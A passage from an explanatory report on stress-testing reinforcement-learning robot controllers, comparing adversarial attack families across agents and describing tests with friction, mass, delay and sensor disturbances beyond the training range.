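| HalfCheetah, RADIAL + SA, learned weight | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |
| Walker2d, SA, fixed weight | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Mono | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |

No attack family was strongest against every agent. Of the 24 agents, Robust Sarsa did the most damage to 13, SA-RL to eight and PA-AD to only three, although PA-AD supplied 1,296 of the 2,328 attackers for each agent. Adding more attackers from one family therefore does not replace trying another. A tester who used only Robust Sarsa would have put RaC-Mono's worst return on Walker2d at 2,667 instead of 1,603.

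The results may still be optimistic because of how Andam and colleagues chose the agents. They trained many versions, removed those that did badly against 40 attackers, ran the full set of attacks on the rest, and reported the version that did best. They therefore used the same attacks to choose the winner and to score it. A fairer final test would use attackers that weren't used in the selection.

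If the deployed system includes a filter or detector, the attacker should train against that too. None of the attacks on *RoAd-RL*'s filters did this.

### Include disturbances that training left out

A robot may do well within the range of conditions it trained in and fail just outside it. For the G1 humanoid, Chen and colleagues tested conditions inside the randomized training range, at its edges and beyond it. The most extreme tests included these:

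| Condition | Range in randomized training | Test beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of body parts | 70% to 130% of normal | 150% |
| Centre of mass | Up to 0.1 m from normal | 0.15 m |
| Random error in torque | Up to 10% of the motor's limit | 20% |
| Action delay | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

Testing at several distances shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses. A gradual decline gives an operator time to notice that a motor is wearing out.

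Tests should vary the pattern of a disturbance over time as well as its strength. Glossop tested agents that had trained without disturbance under random noise, sudden lasting changes, brief pulses and repeating waves. A lasting change did much more harm than random noise. A two-step pulse in the observations had no effect even when it was very large, but a repeating wave soon reduced the returns to zero. A sensor test that used only short pulses would not have revealed this weakness.

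Measurements from the real machine can keep the tests realistic. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues used hardware logs to estimate an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and a command error of 0.020 radians (about 1.1 degrees). Both values fell at the second of their four test levels, so the tests also covered milder and harsher conditions. Engineers can repeat the measurements after months of use, when the motors and sensors have aged, and extend the tests if the values have moved towards the edge of the tested range.
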